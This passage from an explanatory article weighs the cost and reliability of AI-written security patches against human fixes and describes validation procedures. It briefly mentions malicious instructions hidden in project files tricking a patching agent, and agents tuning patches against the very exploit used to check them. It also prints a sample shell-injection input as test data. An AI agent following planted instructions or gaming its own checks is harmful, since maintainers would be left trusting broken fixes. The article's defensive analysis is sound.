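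Trail of Bits accepts the paper's criticism of its patch, but points out that the paper documents the same crash in the maintainer's patch. This suggests that the task was difficult for anyone. Avoiding the crash required thinking about what would happen during cleanup, long after the code with the original bug had run. A test that only reproduced the original error would have passed both patches. Comparing the agent's cleanup code with the maintainer's would also have missed the crash, because both contained it.

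flyingpenguin combines this case with the Linux maintainers' faulty first fix for Copy Fail and concludes that the only human clean-fix rate in the paper is zero out of two. Two fixes are far too few for a rate, but they are reason enough not to assume that a person would have scored anywhere near 100 percent on the same six vulnerabilities.

### What a fair comparison would need

Trail of Bits proposes comparing developers who work with agents with developers who work without them, on similar tasks and in similar conditions. The researchers would measure how good the first patch is and how much review and revision it takes to reach a correct one. This is closer to the choice most teams face than comparing a person with an unattended agent. Adding a third group of agents working alone would also show what the developers contribute.

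All the groups would need the same vulnerabilities, the same reports and the same freedom to run code. If some agents get a misleading diagnosis, some developers should get it too, which would show whether people are better at noticing the mistake. Graders shouldn't know who wrote the patches, and they should check for new vulnerabilities and broken features as well as the original flaw.

Comparisons of AI and human patches depend as much on which developers are chosen as on which models. Maintainers know their own code, which gives them an advantage over an agent that has never worked on the project. But many companies have to patch software that nobody on their current team wrote, and for them the fairer comparison is between an agent and a developer who is new to the code.

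Such an experiment would also need many more than six vulnerabilities. If people's first fixes failed 12.5 percent of the time and agents' failed 25 percent of the time, researchers would need about 150 vulnerabilities in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. They would need more to detect a smaller difference.

Getting developers to write hundreds of patches for an experiment would be expensive, but Trail of Bits already has records of more than 2,000 first fixes. With its clients' permission, it could give agents the same reports and code versions the developers had. Engineers could then grade both sets of patches without knowing which came from agents. The agents would have to work without web access, and the researchers would have to exclude any fix a model might have seen in training. The firm hasn't announced plans to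 do this.

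## What it costs to check a patch, and how to do it

Generating a patch with AI costs a few dollars, so most of the expense is in checking whether the patch is any good. Mierczuk and colleagues argued that using AI patches without human review does more harm than good on average, and that reviewing a patch for a complicated vulnerability may take as much work as writing one.

### Using a patch that nobody has reviewed

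The expected value of a patch is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by how often each occurs. Suppose that closing the vulnerability is worth 1 and adding a new one costs 1. Let *b* be the cost of wrongly changing the program's behaviour, and *f* the cost of believing that an open vulnerability is closed. With the study's percentages for S1 to S5, the expected value is

0.260 + 0.201(1 − *b*) − 0.493*f* + 0.023(1 − 1) − 0.022(1 + *f*) = 0.439 − 0.201*b* − 0.515*f*

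If a fix that changes behaviour loses half its value (*b* = 0.5), the result is negative when *f* is above about 0.66. If it loses none of its value, the result is negative only when *f* is above 0.85.

The size of *f* depends on what would have happened without the AI patch. If a company's good security team would have written a proper fix within a week, a working AI patch gains the company a week of protection, while a faulty one may leave it exposed for months because everyone thinks the problem is solved. In that case *f* is well above 1, and the researchers are right. But a project that would never have fixed the flaw loses little if the AI patch fails, since the flaw would have stayed open anyway. Trail of Bits wants AI to help maintainers without a security team fix such flaws. For them the expected value could be positive even at the study's low success rates, as long as the patch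 doesn't break anything important.

### The price of one clean fix

An attempt cost $2.11 on average with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8, according to 1Password, including the automated validation. All 6,480 attempts therefore cost about $16,000. If 26 percent of patches are clean, it takes about four attempts to get a clean one:

GPT-5.5: $2.11 ÷ 0.26 ≈ $8

Opus 4.8: $2.81 ÷ 0.26 ≈ $11

For that money a developer gets about four patches, of which one is probably clean, but the developer doesn't know which one. 1Password notes that its figures exclude the cost of confirming that a patch closes the vulnerability and preserves the program's behaviour.

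Suppose, purely as an assumption, that a reviewer costs $100 an hour, spends an hour on each patch and always judges correctly. With $2.46 per attempt, the average for the two models, a clean fix costs

($2.46 + $100) ÷ 0.26 ≈ $394

Only about $9 of this pays for the AI. A developer could spend ten times as much on the AI for each attempt, perhaps by raising the effort setting, and break even if the clean-fix rate rose from 26 to 32 percent.

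Automatic tests can reduce the cost by rejecting bad patches before a person sees them. If *p* is the share of patches that are clean and *d* is the share of bad patches that the tests reject, the cost of a clean fix is

($2.46 + $100 × [*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)]) ÷ *p*

This assumes that the tests cost nothing and never reject a clean patch. The rates in the table come from the study, and the dollar amounts depend on the assumed reviewer:

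| Clean-fix rate | Tests reject no bad patches | Tests reject half | Tests reject 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (hardest vulnerability) | $3,415 | $1,799 | $505 |
| 15% (wrong information) | $683 | $400 | $173 |
| 26% (average) | $394 | $252 | $138 |
| 31% (correct information only) | $331 | $219 | $130 |
| 60% (easiest vulnerability) | $171 | $137 | $111 |

At the average clean-fix rate, tests that reject 90 percent of bad patches would save more money than using a model with a 60 percent clean-fix rate and no tests. Putting better information in the prompt raises the rate from 26 to 31 percent and saves only $63.

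The average row is too optimistic for a team that has to fix every vulnerability on a list. Getting one clean fix for each of the six in the study would take at least 52 patches on average, or nearly nine per vulnerability:

1 ÷ 0.03 + 1 ÷ 0.60 + 4 ÷ 0.2325 ≈ 52

The last term treats the four middle vulnerabilities as equally hard, and any differences would raise the total. The hardest vulnerability alone would account for 33 of the 52. A sensible team would stop asking the AI long before that and write the fix itself.

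Rejecting 90 percent of bad patches is also difficult. In the trials that Trail of Bits reanalysed, at least 1,487 of the 3,067 patches weren't clean, and the supplied exploit still worked against 433. A team that reran the exploit would therefore have rejected at most 29 percent of the bad patches. That share is low partly because many of the agents had already used the exploit to correct their work. Letting an agent run a test may improve its patch, but it makes the test less useful for telling good patches from bad ones. A team that wants an independent check should keep some tests away from the agent.

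More thorough validation still lets many bad patches through. According to a daily.dev summary of a post about OSS-CRS, an open-source framework for AI bug-fixing systems, 20 to 40 percent of AI patches are wrong despite passing automated validation. At that rate, a reviewer would have to read between 1.25 and 1.7 patches for each correct one. OSS-CRS can combine patches from several systems to increase the share that are correct, but the summary doesn't include a figure for the improvement.

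### Is judging a patch as much work as writing one?

Wheeler quotes the researchers' prediction that people who audit AI patches will spend most of their time rejecting "an avalanche of unnecessary code". The researchers reason that anyone who understands a vulnerability well enough to judge a patch with confidence usually understands it well enough to write a good one.

This is a stronger objection than the dollar figures, but a reviewer who has understood a vulnerability doesn't have to start again with the next patch for it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that understanding the vulnerability takes four hours, writing and testing a fix takes another two, and checking each AI patch takes half an hour.

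By hand: 4 + 2 = 6 hours

With AI: 4 + 0.5 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 5.9 hours

The AI saves almost no time here. In general, it saves time only if checking a patch takes less than *p* times as long as writing one. At the study's average, that means less than about a quarter as long. The same condition applies when the reviewer checks one AI patch and writes a fix by hand if it is bad. Even if checking took no time, the AI could save at most the two hours of writing, so it helps least when most of the work is understanding the problem, as is probably the case for many complicated vulnerabilities.

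But the researchers compared AI patches with a "known-good patch" by a person, and people's patches need checking too. One in eight first fixes by Trail of Bits' clients failed to resolve the reported flaw. If a second person also spends four hours understanding the vulnerability and half an hour checking the handwritten fix, the total rises to 10.5 hours, compared with 5.9 hours for an AI patch with one human reviewer. So whether AI saves work may depend less on the model than on whether the team already has someone review every patch. With the AI patch, though, only one person has understood the vulnerability, and nobody is likely to catch that person's mistakes.

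A rejected patch can still be useful. The maintainers who revised 33 of the Patch the Planet pull requests before merging them presumably found that easier than starting again. Nobody has published measurements of how long reviewers take to check AI security patches compared with writing their own, so the researchers' claim is plausible but unmeasured.

In their abstract, Mierczuk and colleagues recommended tightly constrained environments and oversight from skilled engineers who know the codebase. They didn't conclude that developers should stop using AI for this work, but the engineers they recommended for oversight are the ones whose time costs the most.

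### Running the patched program

Anthropic advised 1Password to make verification "execution-grounded rather than inspection-based", meaning developers should run the patched program and see what happens instead of relying on reading the code. It wanted experts to remain the final reviewers "at current model capabilities".

An automated test with a memory checker caught the off-by-one error in Linux, which the AI graders mostly missed. But running a program only shows what happens with the inputs someone tries, so it can't expose a fragile fix such as complete escaping in Spring AI.

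Anthropic's own patching tool, *patch*, leaves it to people to apply the patches. It is a skill, a set of instructions that a coding agent loads for a particular kind of task. It takes a list of verified vulnerabilities and writes proposed changes to a folder, where a person can review them and apply them separately. Anthropic deliberately left out an option to apply patches so that malicious instructions hidden in a project's files couldn't trick the agent into using it.

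### Trail of Bits' four steps

Trail of Bits released a skill called post-patch-validation along with its September critique. The agent receives the vulnerability report and the code before and after the patch, then works through four tasks. On the invented website that passes visitors' text to the shell, they might look like this:

| Task | Example | What it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the original bug with a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new | `example.com; cat passwords.txt` reveals the password file only before the patch | Patches that don't stop the known attack |
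| Test another path to the same failure | Replace the semicolon with a vertical bar, or put the text in the nightly job's list | Incomplete filters and missed parallel paths |
| Check for regressions and new vulnerabilities | Confirm that `server-2.example.com` still works | Behaviour-changing fixes and new flaws |
| Treat broken runs as inconclusive | If the website doesn't start, ignore the result and repair the test | Failed builds that look like evidence |

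The first task also exposes useless tests, since a test that passes on both versions can't show that the patch fixed anything. The fourth task matters because a crash caused by a missing library can look like a successful attack on the old code, and a patched program that never starts will appear to resist every attack.

For the second task, the skill requires at least one variant based on the root cause, and Trail of Bits suggests a different caller or a cleanup path. A cleanup test might have caught the crash in both freenginx fixes. But one variant may not be enough, because the agent's freenginx patch closed two of the three vulnerable paths, and a single extra test could easily have used one of those two.

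The third task has a similar gap. The agent must compare behaviour that should stay the same and test security properties around the changed code. It must also run at least one of three checks: the project's tests, a memory checker or a short fuzzing session. An agent that ran only the project's tests could miss the off-by-one error in Linux or the use-after-free in Chrome. A careful team would require the memory checker for changes to C or C++ code. None of the four tasks is designed to detect a fragile fix that blocks every input anyone can think of.

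Trail of Bits hasn't reported how much the skill improves patches, and it didn't use the skill in the Patch the Planet work it described. The second task does have some evidence behind it. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof-of-Vulnerability Generation with Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes PoVGEN, which searches a program for paths to a known flaw and uses a language model to work out what input would follow them. Its inputs exposed six flawed patches and five previously unreported vulnerabilities.

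PatchBench gives a rough estimate of how many bad patches such a check might reject. Its best agent wrote 81 patches that stopped the sample crash but were still faulty, and about 33 of them, or 40 percent, failed when the researchers tried related inputs. In the example with the $100 reviewer, tests this effective would reduce the cost of a clean fix from $394 to about $280. The estimate is for crashes in C and C++ programs, where the researchers had two fuzzers to find the inputs. An agent that writes one or two variants by hand may catch fewer bad patches.

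OpenAI offers similar checks in Codex. After a developer reads and applies the proposed changes, a "Verify fix" command reruns the original exploit or the strongest substitute available. It also runs the relevant project tests, checks legitimate behaviour and looks for nearby ways around the patch. OpenAI advises developers to reject patches that include unrelated cleanup or weaken another security control. A person still has to review the results and decide whether to close the report. OpenAI's instructions don't include any measured improvement either.

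### Who should do the checking

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2026) advises developers never to trust AI patches blindly and to require automated tests and human peer review before merging them. Tests can catch patches that break features or fail to stop known attacks, while a reviewer who knows the project is more likely to notice a patch that fixes a symptom but not the underlying flaw.

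The foundation also recommends turning every fixed vulnerability into a permanent check, such as a regression test, a fuzzing setup or a rule for static analysis, which examines code without running it. For example, a rule against calling the SpEL evaluator in Spring AI's filter code would flag the call if another developer reintroduced it a year later. Someone has to understand the root cause only once, to write the rule.

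The guide also recommends separating the search for vulnerabilities from their confirmation, because an agent that does both often dismisses real ones. The same reasoning would favour having one agent write a patch and another check it, since an agent that has misunderstood the flaw may write tests based on the same misunderstanding. Wheeler warns that the guide's tips on fixing and verifying are not guarantees, and neither he nor the foundation gives figures for how much each one helps.

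Tim Jarrett, vice president of product at Veracode, expects people won't have time to examine everything. He told CyberScoop that teams will need automated review, preferably by a different tool from the one that wrote the code. He suggested that 90 percent of the time, a person might just ask whether the automated review looked good, so that people could concentrate on the remaining cases.

The 1Password study partly tests this idea. The two models gave different outcomes to 36.8 percent of patches, so a person who reviewed only the disagreements would have skipped nearly two-thirds of the patches. But the skipped patches would have included any defects that both models missed. For complicated vulnerabilities, agreement between two models may therefore justify reviewing a patch later, but it is a poor reason to skip the review. Jarrett considers it premature to let agents merge code freely.

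Trail of Bits has tried to make human review quicker with another skill, review-walkthrough. It arranges all the changes in a logical reading order and shows possible problems beside the relevant code, where an engineer can add comments. It could reduce the half hour per patch in the earlier example, though Trail of Bits gives no measurement of the time saved.

1Password suggests that teams run its FLAWED software on vulnerabilities they have already fixed, then compare the AI patches with the known fixes. At the study's prices, 20 attempts on each of ten old vulnerabilities would cost about $500. The team would also need time to prepare the specifications and grade the patches. It would learn its clean-fix rate and could see how many bad patches its tests reject. Private code is best for this, because the fixes for public vulnerabilities may be in a model's training data.

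Researchers could also use 1Password's published patches to compare the checks. They could run post-patch-validation on a sample and have experts grade the same patches without seeing the results. They would need to count both the bad fixes that the procedure catches and the clean ones it wrongly rejects. If it rejected a third of the clean fixes, for example, a team would have to generate 50% more patches to get the same number of usable ones.
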